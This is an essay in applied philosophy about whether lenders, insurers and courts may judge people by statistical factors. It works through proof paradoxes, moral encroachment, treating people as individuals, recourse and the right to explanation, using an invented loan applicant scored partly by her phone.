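Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask whether you would want your children to live under a legal system that convicts only on evidence that philosophers of knowledge approve of, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

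Their practical argument for distrusting statistical evidence is about incentives. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98 percent of the people inside haven't paid and courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so he might as well climb the fence. If courts rely on witnesses and cameras, he has a reason to pay.

Requiring sensitivity would rule out too much evidence in the loan case. The applicant's phone would be the same whether or not she was going to repay, but so would her payment history, which is already fixed. The argument from incentives does distinguish the two, because counting repayment records encourages people to pay their bills and counting phones doesn't. This gives society a reason to prefer scores based on repayment records, but it doesn't show that scoring the applicant by her phone wrongs her. The loan contract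 also already gives her a reason to repay.

### Would a mistake need explaining?

Smith himself thinks a court should require evidence that gives a claim "normic support" as well as a high probability. Evidence does this when the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation. She might have lied or hallucinated, or another company might have copied the logo. But if the court relied on Blue Bus's share of the market, the bus could just happen to have been one of the others. Testimony against Joe can provide normic support, but the figure of 99 in 100 can't, because everyone knows in advance that one person with a television is innocent. The rodeo figures fail for the same reason, since 499 people are known to have paid.

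By Smith's test, a lender could have good grounds for some approvals but would hardly ever have good grounds for predicting a default, even from a factor that everyone recognizes as relevant. If someone has paid every bill for ten years and then defaults, we assume that something happened, such as an illness or the loss of a job. A good repayment record therefore supports the belief that she will repay. But if the invented applicant got her loan and repaid it, nobody would ask why someone with that phone had repaid. We also wouldn't be puzzled if someone who missed two payments last year repaid a loan this year.

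The standard may also be too demanding for courts. When the police find a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database, the match could be a coincidence that needs no special explanation. Smith accepts that his standard would block a conviction on that evidence alone. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA matches fail the standard, so does almost all the other evidence prosecutors use at trial. Smith has since defended his account, but in the original paper he concedes that he hasn't shown why it should matter legally whether a court's mistakes need explaining. An innocent prisoner might reasonably care only about how often courts make mistakes.

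### Do moral stakes raise the standard of evidence?

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a party at a club in Washington. A woman mistook him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the Black men in the building that evening worked there, her guess would probably have been right, but many people think she wronged him by making it.

Some philosophers conclude that moral considerations affect what it is reasonable to believe. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* defines moral encroachment as the view that a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong a person or group. Its defenders differ on how this works. Sarah Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may be an exception, a possibility that statistics alone can't exclude. Renée Bolinger emphasizes the harm from acting on mistaken generalizations,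 which can fall on the same people repeatedly. Rima Basu thinks a belief can wrong someone even if the believer never acts on it. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021), Basu accepts that defenders must show that moral considerations are necessary to justify at least some beliefs.

If they are right, a lender should need stronger evidence to refuse a mortgage than to refuse credit for a €300 sofa. But a mistaken approval can also do harm, by leaving someone with a debt she can't pay, so it isn't obvious whether the belief that she will repay or the belief that she won't should need stronger evidence. The extra evidence could also be more statistics, such as phone data from another 100,000 borrowers. Moss's version does object to statistics as such, but a person with a bad repayment record may be an exception too.

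Gardiner rejects moral encroachment, the view that the immorality of a belief can make it irrational. Her example is someone who knows that most of the women at a firm are administrative assistants and concludes that a particular woman there probably is one. *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (Journal Entries, 2020) summarizes her view that evidence alone should settle what we believe, and that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack support or rest on bad statistical reasoning. The woman at the club, for instance, might have paid attention to Franklin's skin and ignored his clothes. If Gardiner is right, a lender with sound statistics has no mistaken belief to correct, so any wrong must lie in how it treats the applicant.

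Jessie Munton, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), describes how people can believe a true generalization but be wrong about where else it holds. The figure for women at Gardiner's firm might be correct but depend entirely on whom the firm has hired. A visitor who took it as a fact about what women are suited to would expect it to hold at another firm, and would misjudge the women there.

A lender could make the same error with the phone factor. Past borrowers with this kind of phone may have defaulted more often, but a lender that concludes that such people are unreliable treats a pattern in its own files as a fact about their character, and may rely on that pattern where it no longer holds. Even if the pattern predicted new borrowers' defaults well, it wouldn't justify the belief about character. Munton's criticism wouldn't apply to a lender that used the score without drawing that conclusion.

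### Is all evidence about people statistical?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer disputes an assumption behind most of these arguments, that we could use evidence that doesn't depend on generalizations about other people. We trust a witness who reports a blue bus because people with normal eyesight usually get colors right, and we trust fingerprints because we have never found two people with the same ones. If every judgment about a person relies on what is generally true of others, a ban on statistical judgment would leave us with no way to judge anyone.

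Chiao illustrates this with two bail hearings. In one, the judge follows an algorithm that scores defendants by age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, the judge considers the defendant's manner, his lack of steady work and his drug problem, then orders him detained. This judge is relying on generalizations too, such as how people without steady work tend to behave, although the hearing feels more personal. The main difference is that someone has tested the algorithm's generalizations. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for hidden rules of this kind in misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, by training a separate model on each judge's decisions. They suggest that when a model can't explain a decision, the judge may be responding to something individual about the case, although the judge might also just be inconsistent.

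Thomson had already answered a version of this argument. She is willing to grant that all our evidence about causes may ultimately rest on statistics. A witness's record of getting colors right is a statistic, but we can use it to judge how far to trust the link between this cab and what he says about it, whereas the share of red cabs isn't evidence about any such link. Even if we know only from experience that pressing the T key produces a "t", pressing it still causes the letter to appear.

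Thomson's reply shows that evidence can differ in kind even if all of it depends on generalizations. But given Schauer's argument, the applicant still can't object that the phone is statistical evidence and her repayment record isn't, because a lender cares about her past payments only on the assumption that people tend to keep behaving as they have. Any complaint about the phone in particular must rest on something else, perhaps on what some philosophers call a right to be treated as an individual.

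### Which other people?

A statistical judgment also depends on which group the decision-maker compares someone with. Suppose 12 percent of the lender's past borrowers who matched the applicant on all four factors defaulted. Among those who matched her on everything except the phone and email address, 6 percent did. She is also a nurse, and 3 percent of the nurses defaulted. All three figures are correct, and each describes a group she belongs to. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

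Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson's *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001) discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught bringing heroin through a New York airport. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, which a court estimated from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on a bridge, but nobody based an estimate on how much heroin toll collectors usually carry. Doing so seems absurd, but he belonged to both groups, and the statistics alone don't explain why one group is a better basis than the other.

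The usual advice is to pick the narrowest group for which there is enough data. The lender might look for nurses who matched the applicant on all four factors but find only two. If it added enough details, she would be the only member of the group, and the lender would have no past cases to use. A scoring model avoids this problem by weighting each factor separately, but someone still has to choose the factors. Steele and Colyvan, in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, describe the troubling court cases as those where the probability of guilt comes more or less entirely from a single statistical model.

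Enoch and colleagues reply that witness testimony has the same problem. A witness who is right 70 percent of the time overall may be more accurate by day than by night, and with buses than with faces. They also reject the complaint that courts punish people for belonging to a reference class, because a court that convicts a thief punishes him for the theft, whatever evidence it used.

Both replies seem correct, but the second works less well for lending, because a refused applicant hasn't done anything. The problem also undermines a common defense of scores. The lender can't say that the applicant simply *is* a 12 percent risk, as if it had measured her height, because the figure depends on the choice of columns as well as on her, and she can ask the reason for that choice. The lender might answer that these columns predict more accurately. But when two sets of columns predict equally well,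 it can't give that answer, and it could, without making more mistakes, use the set its applicants would understand.

### From verdicts to forecasts

Courts decide what someone has done, and often whether to blame them for it, whereas a lender predicts what someone will do. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues that the objection to statistical verdicts applies to decisions like the lender's too. In Holm's view, a decision to give someone a loan or a medical examination expresses a judgment about whether that person merits it. A decision-maker should therefore give it only if justified in believing that the person has the quality that merits it, such as being someone who will repay. Holm holds that purely statistical evidence can justify confidence but not belief, so an algorithm that provides nothing else isn't a sufficient basis for the decision.

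One difficulty is that this argument counts against approvals as much as refusals. If a score can't justify the belief that an applicant will repay, the lender shouldn't approve anyone based on a score, including the people with 95 points. Holm also considers a system that screens diabetes patients' eyes as accurately as human experts and decides who sees a specialist. The argument seems to rule out using this system, which Holm finds hard to accept. He concludes that there is always *a* reason against relying on purely statistical evidence, but that gains in accuracy or efficiency can outweigh it. The lender could agree and claim that the gains from its scores are large enough to outweigh that reason.

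Another difficulty is that the lender needn't believe the applicant will default. Suppose it earns $500 on each loan that people repay and loses $5,000 on each default. If it lent to 100 people who matched her on all four factors, 88 would repay and bring in $44,000, while the 12 defaults would cost $60,000. It would lose $16,000 on the group, although each member is much more likely to repay than not. It refuses her for the same reason that people avoid a sandwich shop with a poor record, even if they don't believe that today's sandwich is bad. The example comes from Enoch and colleagues, who think that some decisions about allocating resources may not even raise the suspicion that verdicts based on statistics do.

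The puzzles about verdicts therefore don't show that it is wrong to refuse a loan because of a forecast. They apply fully when people use software to decide what someone has already done, as when the Dutch algorithm was used to accuse parents of welfare fraud. Some lending decisions are also closer to verdicts than they look. Holm imagines a lender that thinks people with full-time jobs merit loans and uses an algorithm to guess, with 95 percent accuracy, who has one. An applicant refused because of a wrong guess could fairly reply that the lender should have asked her. She could prove with a payslip that she has a job, whereas no applicant can yet prove that she will repay a loan.

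Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, also deny that forecasts are inherently suspect. It is reasonable to send police officers to a busy station because thefts are likely there, even though the officers would have gone whether or not a theft took place. They ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a world without the relevant injustices. A camera would still record a crime in such a world, but a neighborhood's past crime figures might no longer predict anything if crime is concentrated there because of segregation and a lack of investment. They expect that a person's ZIP code would also stop predicting creditworthiness. When evidence fails this test, they recommend more caution in using it to impose burdens but see a stronger case for using it to help people.

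Their test could support a complaint about the phone, if phones predict default mainly because some groups have been unjustly kept poor. But the test doesn't favor the reasons that people recognize as relevant. Typing errors in an email address might predict default even in a perfectly just society, because some people would still be careless. A record of late payments might not predict default in that society if the borrower paid late because discrimination by employers had left her short of money.

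## Does treating people as individuals rule out some kinds of factor?

A man applies to insure his bright red sports car. Cars like it have far more accidents than others, so the insurer quotes him a high price. He is a very skilled driver, and he objects that the insurer is judging him by what other people have done in similar cars. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* to examine the common complaint that a decision-maker has failed to treat someone as an individual. The loan applicant could make the same complaint about being judged by her phone. If the complaint is sound, lenders should perhaps ignore some facts even though they predict well.

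The driver can't reasonably expect the insurer to judge him without comparing him to anyone. Some insurers charge less if a customer installs a black box that records how they drive. The insurer can interpret one driver's recordings only by comparing them with other drivers' recordings and accidents, even though the scheme looks like judging each driver on merit. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that if relying on group statistics were enough to deny people's individuality, every algorithmic decision system would deny it by design.

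### What the driver could be asking for

In 2011 the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that treating someone as an individual means taking account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, whether statistical or not. By this definition, the driver has a good complaint if the insurer could easily have checked his driving record and didn't.

The definition gives an odd result for the loan if "relevant" means statistically relevant. The phone data improved the lender's forecasts and was available for almost nothing, so the lender had to count it in order to treat the applicant as an individual. If "relevant" means morally relevant, the definition doesn't help, because the applicant and the lender disagree about whether the phone is morally relevant.

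Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, raises a different objection, that the definition doesn't explain why we owe it to people to use the available information. If you misjudge a cup because you ignored available information, you haven't wronged the cup. The definition also excuses anyone who can't get better information. Beeghly imagines a man, raised in a closed sect, who sees gay rights protestors from a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. He may have used all the information he had, but Beeghly thinks he still wrongs them.

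Eidelson's *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* argues that people, unlike cups, are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning they can reflect on what they want and shape their own lives. Judging people without regard to the choices they have made is like judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. Decision-makers should therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has shaped her life, if it is relevant and reasonably available. An employer fails to do this if it rejects an applicant for an old criminal record despite obvious evidence that he has turned his life around.

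Eidelson adds that predictions about people must leave room for them to choose. Beeghly illustrates this with a party guest who expects a woman to pick up a baby. The guest belittles her capacity to decide if he thinks biology compels women to love babies, but not if he only thinks most women like them.

The invented lender does fairly well by these standards. It counts the applicant's repayment record, which reflects her choices. It also forecasts that 12 percent of similar borrowers will default, which is consistent with her being free to repay. She could argue that the phone shouldn't be able to outweigh a good record. But Eidelson doesn't specify how much weight is reasonable, and he holds that respect for individuals never requires anyone to exclude true and relevant facts.

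Treating people as individuals may even require decision-makers to consider facts that people didn't choose, such as their race and sex. Eidelson describes a graduate school that wants students with initiative and looks at whether they found mentors among their professors. Professors respond more readily to white men, so other students need more initiative to build the same record. An admissions committee that doesn't know an applicant's race and sex will misjudge what the applicant has done.

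Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, doubt that treating people as individuals is a matter of respecting their autonomy. Wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but doesn't obviously deny their individuality. They think we should pay attention to people's agency, including what they believe, want and intend. The applicant's phone does badly by this standard, because it reveals little about whether she intends to repay. But her debt relative to income also reveals little about that, since it mostly shows whether she will be able to repay.

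Beeghly concludes that no version of the complaint explains everything that is wrong with stereotyping. A lost child who looks for someone in a store uniform judges a stranger by group membership and does nothing wrong. When ignoring someone's individuality is wrong, some deeper wrong, such as disrespect, has to explain why. This seems right, and it means the loan applicant has to say what the deeper wrong is in her case.

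Failing to treat someone as an individual could mean judging them carelessly. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that before applying a rule learned from data, a decision-maker should check that the person isn't an exception to it, and should check more carefully the more harm a mistake would do. They cite a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to let states make the death penalty automatic for a crime, because a court must first consider the offender's character and record. A lender that took this seriously could still score applicants by their phones, but it might have a loan officer look again at anyone with a good repayment record and a bad phone score.

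### Punishing people for what they can't control

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen rules out whole kinds of factor, at least when police and courts decide whom to search, detain or sentence for longer. For Jorgensen, the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. Crimes committed by some members of a group don't weaken the other members' claim to be left alone.

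Jorgensen sets three conditions for using a factor to predict crime:

- People must be able to control the factor deliberately.
- They must be able to find out that the authorities use it.
- If using it places burdens on people that they can't avoid, it must also benefit those same people by more than it costs them.

These conditions exclude age, race and sex, as well as signs of disadvantage such as neighborhood, income and education. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) similarly argues that punishment should depend on what people do when they have the knowledge and resources to choose. Some of the tools Dancy criticizes raise people's risk scores because their parents neglected them or because they have experienced domestic violence.

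Excluding so many factors makes prediction harder. COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use, draws on up to 137 facts about a person and is right about 68 percent of the time. Jorgensen reports that a crude rule using only date of birth and number of past convictions did better. The first condition would exclude date of birth. Jorgensen accepts that the remaining factors may predict street crime too poorly to be worth using, but is more hopeful about financial fraud, where suspects are usually well off and extra scrutiny does them little harm.

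It isn't clear that lenders should have to meet the same conditions. Jorgensen's argument depends on the state's power to lock people up, and on the idea that citizens must be able to plan their lives to stay out of trouble with the law. A lender that refuses an application has much less power over the applicant. Jorgensen allows that a similar claim may hold outside the law but doesn't argue for it. The arguments about control therefore need to be tested directly on loans and insurance.

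### Could the person have changed it?

People cannot change some facts about themselves, such as their country of birth. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the worry that decisions based on such facts leave people with no say in what happens to them. The worry is greatest when another, equally accurate rule would let people improve their chances.

But nobody can change last year's missed payments either. The usual answer is that the borrower could have paid on time. So the test is whether she had a fair chance to avoid the bad mark, not whether she can remove it now.

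Some decisions can properly rest on factors a person can't control. Most patients didn't choose their illness, but it is the most relevant fact about them when a hospital decides on treatment. A hospital that considered only what people could control would have to ignore a child's leukemia. Lack of control matters more when a decision imposes a penalty than when it responds to a need.

Other facts can be changed in principle, but not by the person in question. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the word *recourse* for people's ability to get a different decision by changing something about themselves. If a lender counts the neighborhood, some applicants can't afford to move to a better one. The phone has the same problem. Suppose a paid email account would give the invented applicant three of the eight points she needs, and an $800 phone would give her the other five. She could pass next week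 if she had $800 to spare, but she might need a loan to buy the phone.

Recourse isn't worth much if it only lets people game the score. In Jorgensen's example of a better kind, students who practice for the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, also get better at the reasoning that law school requires. The driver could ask for recourse of this kind. His premium stays the same however well he drives, and he can lower it only by selling the car. If the insurer also counted his driving record, the driver would have a reason to drive carefully.

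A third group of facts are things other people did. If someone pushes a man into you and you drop a vase, you blame the person who pushed him. By the same reasoning, it seems unfair to count missed payments against a borrower whose employer went bankrupt owing her wages. The state laws on car insurance and deaths in the family rest on this idea of culpability. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think nobody could apply it consistently, because most of the facts lenders use, including income, result only partly from choices.

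Culpability may also be the wrong test for a loan. The lender isn't blaming the applicant. If she has lost her job through no fault of her own, a loan she can't repay will still hurt her. Culpability seems more relevant to prices, but even there it does little to settle who should pay. Suppose an insurer charges people more if they live near a badly designed intersection. They are paying for an engineer's mistake, but if they don't, the insurer's other customers will, and those customers are no more to blame for it.

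### Chosen but apparently irrelevant

It seems stranger for a lender to count the applicant's phone than a period of illness, even though she chose her phone and her email address. If choice made a factor fair, she would have less to complain about than someone whose lender counted an illness.

Part of the explanation is that when she bought the phone, she didn't know a lender would look at it, so she couldn't take that into account. The lender could deal with this by publishing its criteria a year in advance, but she could still ask what her phone has to do with repaying a loan.

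Publishing the criteria would also put pressure on people to change the behavior being counted. Jorgensen quotes the legal scholar Underwood, who warned in 1979 against basing predictions on behavior that people can control but generally regard as private. A lender that gave points for being married, for example, would give people a financial reason to marry. Choosing a phone is less personal than choosing to marry, but if enough small choices affect credit, people will have to think about lenders whenever they shop.

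The driver chose his car too, and he probably knew that sports cars cost more to insure. He can also see why a powerful car might have more accidents, but he may not see why its red paint is relevant. Whether people can control a factor is separate from whether they can recognize it as relevant, and all four combinations occur.

| | Easy to see why it matters | Hard to see why it matters |
|---|---|---|
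| Person can control it | Paying bills on time, for a loan | Type of phone, for a loan |
| Person can't control it | An illness, for medical treatment | Birth between 1981 and 1987, for an electricity deposit |

Arguments from control therefore give the recognition requirement little support. They count against some factors that people readily recognize as relevant, such as payments missed because of someone else's bankruptcy. They would also allow a lender to consider an applicant's phone if the lender announced the rule in advance and applicants could afford to change phones. Anyone who would still object must think there is something wrong with using a factor that people don't recognize as relevant, even if they can control it.

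### The price of being judged more closely

The driver and the loan applicant both say they want to be treated as individuals, but he wants the insurer to consider more about him, namely his skill, while she wants the lender to consider less about her.

Giving him what he wants would reduce his privacy, because the insurer has to watch him to find out how well he drives. A black box can record where he goes as well as how hard he brakes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that Schauer, Lippert-Rasmussen and others think decision-makers may rely on limited information when the burdens of getting more, which here include the intrusion, would outweigh the benefits.

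Even if the box is voluntary, a careful driver who refuses it can end up paying more. Suppose half the people who own this kind of car are careful and cost the insurer $1,000 a year each in claims, while the other half cost $2,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $1,500 to cover the claims. Once most of the careful drivers install boxes and pay $1,000, the insurer can assume that anyone without a box is careless and charge them $2,000. A careful driver who doesn't want to be tracked then pays $500 more than before the boxes existed, even though his driving hasn't changed.

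Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that some information is cheap to collect because people would gladly volunteer it. The driver might have a certificate from an advanced driving course, but he can't mention it if the online form has no field for it. They also ask whose costs should count. An insurer may decide that checking certificates isn't worth the trouble, even if the drivers who have them would save a lot of money. The insurer might reply that its customers would have to pay for the checks, but it could accept a smaller profit instead.

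Even with very intrusive data, a decision-maker would misjudge some people. The insurer can learn that an intersection is dangerous only if enough of its customers live nearby. Cen and Raghavan add that decision-makers never see some relevant facts. For example, a computer science department that looks only at applicants' grades and undergraduate subject will miss people who learned the field at work.

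The privacy objection is much weaker in the loan applicant's case, since the lender needs no new data to stop using her phone as a factor. It might still want more data to make up for the lost accuracy. Six months of bank statements would probably be enough, and she would easily see why her rent, wages and debts mattered. But the statements would also show the lender what she spends at the pharmacy. Many borrowers might rather pay the extra $50 per loan that leaving out the phone would cost than share their statements.

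## Do people have a moral claim to be given reasons they could accept?

The lender has a kind of power over the applicant, because it decides whether she gets the money, she had no say in its criteria, and she may not find another offer. Many political philosophers hold that anyone with power over people must be able to justify its use to those people, and not only to shareholders or voters. If they are right, the applicant may be able to object that nobody could justify the phone factor to her, whether or not she could have bought a different phone.

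How much a loan applicant gains from a moral claim to reasons she could accept depends on whether the lender must get her actual agreement on each factor, have reasons she could reasonably agree to, or only justify its scoring rule as a whole.

### Tests for the use of power

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. To apply this test, we compare individuals' objections to a principle with other individuals' objections to the alternatives. The applicant objects to a principle that lets lenders count phones, because she would be denied a loan under it. But a man with a good phone and a short credit history would be denied a loan if counting phones were banned, so he objects to the ban. Every other borrower would pay about $50 more under the ban, but Scanlon doesn't let small losses to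 many people add up to outweigh a large loss to one, so the lender can't set the $35,000 total for 700 borrowers against her loan. Since she and the man have equal losses at stake, she needs a further objection, perhaps that she had no way of knowing her phone would matter. Anyone in her position must have reason to make this objection, so it can't depend on her being unusually annoyed. Since Scanlon's test applies to principles, it supports the demand that the lender justify its whole rule, but not that she recognize every factor as relevant.

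Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, quote John Rawls's view that political power should follow a constitution whose essentials "all citizens as free and equal may reasonably be expected to endorse". People of different religions can all endorse a constitution only if the case for it doesn't depend on one religion. Rawls called reasoning that meets this condition public reason, and he allowed it to draw on uncontroversial science. He was writing about the state, but if his test applied to lenders, a lender that refused Scorpios because its founder believed in astrology would fail. The phone factor would do much better, because anyone can check the default figures, whatever they believe. So public reason doesn't clearly favor the factors that people find intuitive. Like Scanlon's test, it best fits the demand for a justifiable rule.

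Rubel and colleagues also discuss Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test, which power passes if people can regard a decision against them as just tough luck. The applicant might well see a single refusal by an eccentric lender that way. She would find it harder to do so if lenders kept using scores based on phones to turn down people with little money. Pettit also requires that citizens share control over their government equally, and borrowers have no control over the lender.

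Rainer Forst, in *The Right to Justification* (2012 in English), holds that every person has a basic right to reasons that meet two conditions. Reciprocity means that you can't claim anything you deny to others, or assume that they share your values and interests. Generality means that you can't ignore the objections of anyone affected. The lender presumably borrows money too, and its directors would demand a better reason if a bank cut off its credit because of the phones they carried, so they should have a better reason for the applicant. Forst describes the right as a qualified veto. The applicant could veto the use of her phone as a factor if the lender has no reason that meets both conditions. She couldn't veto the use of her repayment record, because she would surely ask about a stranger's debts before lending him her own savings. Forst's view comes close to requiring that people could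 reasonably agree to each factor.

Reuben Binns applied public reason to software in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). An organization that relies on an algorithm takes a position on what counts as good evidence and what is fair to consider, and the people it judges may disagree on both points. Binns proposes that the organization should have to justify the system by standards everyone could reasonably accept. This proposal addresses the astrologer case, and it could apply to single factors as well as whole systems. It helps less in the phone case, because the applicant and the lender disagree about whether a reliable correlation is a good enough reason to refuse someone, and reasonable people hold both views.

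### Rationing health care on relevant grounds

The closest relative of the recognition requirement comes from medicine. In the 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how US health insurers decide which treatments to pay for. People disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on a few very sick patients or on many who are less sick, and no theory of justice has settled the matter. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for a fair way of deciding. They called it accountability for reasonableness and gave it four conditions:

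- Publicity: the insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' varied needs with limited money.
- Appeals: patients can challenge a decision, and the insurer revises it if they bring good new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: a regulator or some other body makes sure that the insurer meets the other conditions.

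A fair-minded person, in this account, seeks terms of cooperation that people can justify to each other. Suppose an insurer won't pay for a $200,000 cancer drug because it adds two weeks of life on average, and the money would buy five hip replacements. A patient who wants the drug may disagree with the decision, but she can see that the reason is relevant. If the insurer refused because dying patients rarely sue, she couldn't see that reason as relevant.

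The invented lender could easily meet three of the conditions. It could publish its factors (and accept that some people will game them), let the applicant appeal with proof of her savings, and submit to a regulator. The relevance condition is harder to meet. Fair-minded borrowers want cheap loans and would agree that a lender should consider repayment, but they might not accept a type of phone as a reason to doubt that someone will repay. Daniels and Sabin's condition applies to the reasons themselves, so it supports the demand that people could reasonably agree to each one. But it doesn't let the affected person alone decide what is relevant, so a patient can't make cost irrelevant by insisting that it should never matter.

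In *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* (2008), Alex Friedman argued that the four conditions can't achieve Daniels and Sabin's aim of giving even the people who lose out a reason to abide by the result. The relevance condition looks especially weak. If a fair-minded person is by definition someone who accepts the right sort of reasons, the condition is circular. If she is just someone who wants to cooperate on fair terms, fair-minded people will disagree about what is relevant. Some would put a young patient ahead of an old one, or a non-smoker ahead of a smoker, and others would find both ideas offensive. An insurer or a lender could then listen to whichever fair-minded people agreed with it.

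### Could people reasonably endorse the system?

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check showed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge was against another Catherine Taylor, who lived in Illinois. ChoicePoint, the company that ran the check, had enough information, including a Social Security number, to tell the two women apart, but didn't use it in its instant reports. Taylor later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her.

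In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham analyze her case with a test from their book *Algorithms and autonomy* (2021). An automated system is justifiable to the extent that the people subject to it can reasonably endorse it. This depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how high the stakes are, and how its burdens fall on different people. The background check does badly on this test because it was unreliable and lost Taylor a job over something a stranger had done.

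The phone score does better. It predicts fairly well, the applicant chose her phone, and missing out on a loan is usually less serious than losing a job. The main objection is that its burdens fall mostly on poor people, if they are the ones with cheap phones. The test does not directly address whether a factor seems relevant. Most people would recognize a drug charge as a reason to reject someone for certain jobs, but the problem was that the charge wasn't Taylor's. The test therefore supports requiring a justifiable system, and an odd factor could pass it if the system were accurate and little depended on the result.

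Rubel and colleagues argue that people have a separate claim to information. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident had left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The apartment manager used a screening product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record, although no court had ever convicted Mikhail. The report gave no details of the record, and the manager turned him down without knowing what it was. Arroyo therefore couldn't contest it, unlike Taylor, who knew which accusation she had to disprove.

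Information also helps people form correct beliefs about themselves and their situation, which is part of what Rubel and colleagues call cognitive agency. If the lender gave no reason, the loan applicant might conclude that she manages money badly, even though her repayment record is about as good as that of people who got loans. A letter that mentioned the phone would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't make the phone a better reason for turning her down.

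### The duty to consider a case properly

A loan officer who decides an application while watching a football match seems to wrong the applicant, even if the decision happens to be correct. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what they believe and how they act. In their view, the use of automated systems sometimes violates these duties, and this counts heavily against systems whose workings are opaque. To reach a conclusion about lending, an argument of this kind needs roughly four steps:

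1. Anyone who makes an important decision about a person owes it to her to consider her case properly.
2. Considering it properly means weighing the evidence with care and letting the decision depend on what matters.
3. A lender that can't tell how its system reached a result can't tell whether the result depends on what matters.
4. If the lender adopts the result anyway, it hasn't considered the case properly. This is a strong reason against using the system, though other reasons might outweigh it.

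People who think a private lender doesn't owe applicants reasons they could accept will reject step 1. Step 3 can also be challenged. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did, and a lender with good test results could say that it too knows enough about its system. But results averaged over thousands of borrowers reveal little about how the system handled any one application. Some language models give weight to an application's ID number, and a lender could get good overall results from such a model while refusing a few people because of that number.

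The applicant would have to object to the hypothetical lender's four-line score under step 2, on the grounds that the phone doesn't matter to the decision, because opacity isn't the problem with the score. We can't tell from the duty of consideration whether the phone matters.

The duty also concerns what the decision-maker does, not what the decision subject can see. Doctors who considered a history of skin cancer when giving beds to pneumonia patients could weigh each case carefully and still baffle the patients they turned away. The argument supports deciding on morally relevant grounds, but it doesn't support any of the three versions of the recognition requirement unless we add that people must be able to recognize those grounds.

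*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists several purposes of giving reasons in law, including respect for the person judged, better decisions, and greater authority for whoever makes them, and concludes that many of these purposes serve the human decision-maker. A lender might gain authority from reasons that merely sounded good, so that gain can't show that applicants have a claim to the true reasons.

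### Knowing the rules well enough to use them

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model to identify poor teachers, and the results influenced whom the schools fired. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their scores. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases a right to explanation on what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to plan around the rules, challenge mistakes and unfairness, and have some influence on what the rules are. This matters most in institutions that they can't reasonably avoid. Vredenburgh uses Scanlon's test to argue that people could reasonably reject an arrangement that denied them explanations, because ignorance would be a heavy burden on them and providing explanations would be a fairly small burden on the institutions.

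An Australian program for detecting welfare fraud shows that a useful explanation can be simple. The program took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over two-week periods. Suppose a fruit picker earns $1,000 every two weeks for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The program would calculate that she had earned $500 in every period and demand some of the benefits back. She could find the mistake if she were told the averaging rule, without seeing the code.

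Explanations can also help people discover that a reason is bad. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each, and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in his position would never have complained. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure. Employers and lenders should therefore explain why they think their rules are appropriate, and people should get free expert help in using the explanation.

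A simple explanation of a complex model may be wrong, and an accurate one may be too complicated to use. Vredenburgh recommends high-level descriptions of the rules and accepts some inaccuracy when an institution is handing out benefits. But when an institution imposes serious harms or controls something people are entitled to, it shouldn't use a system so opaque that they can't learn how to follow its rules.

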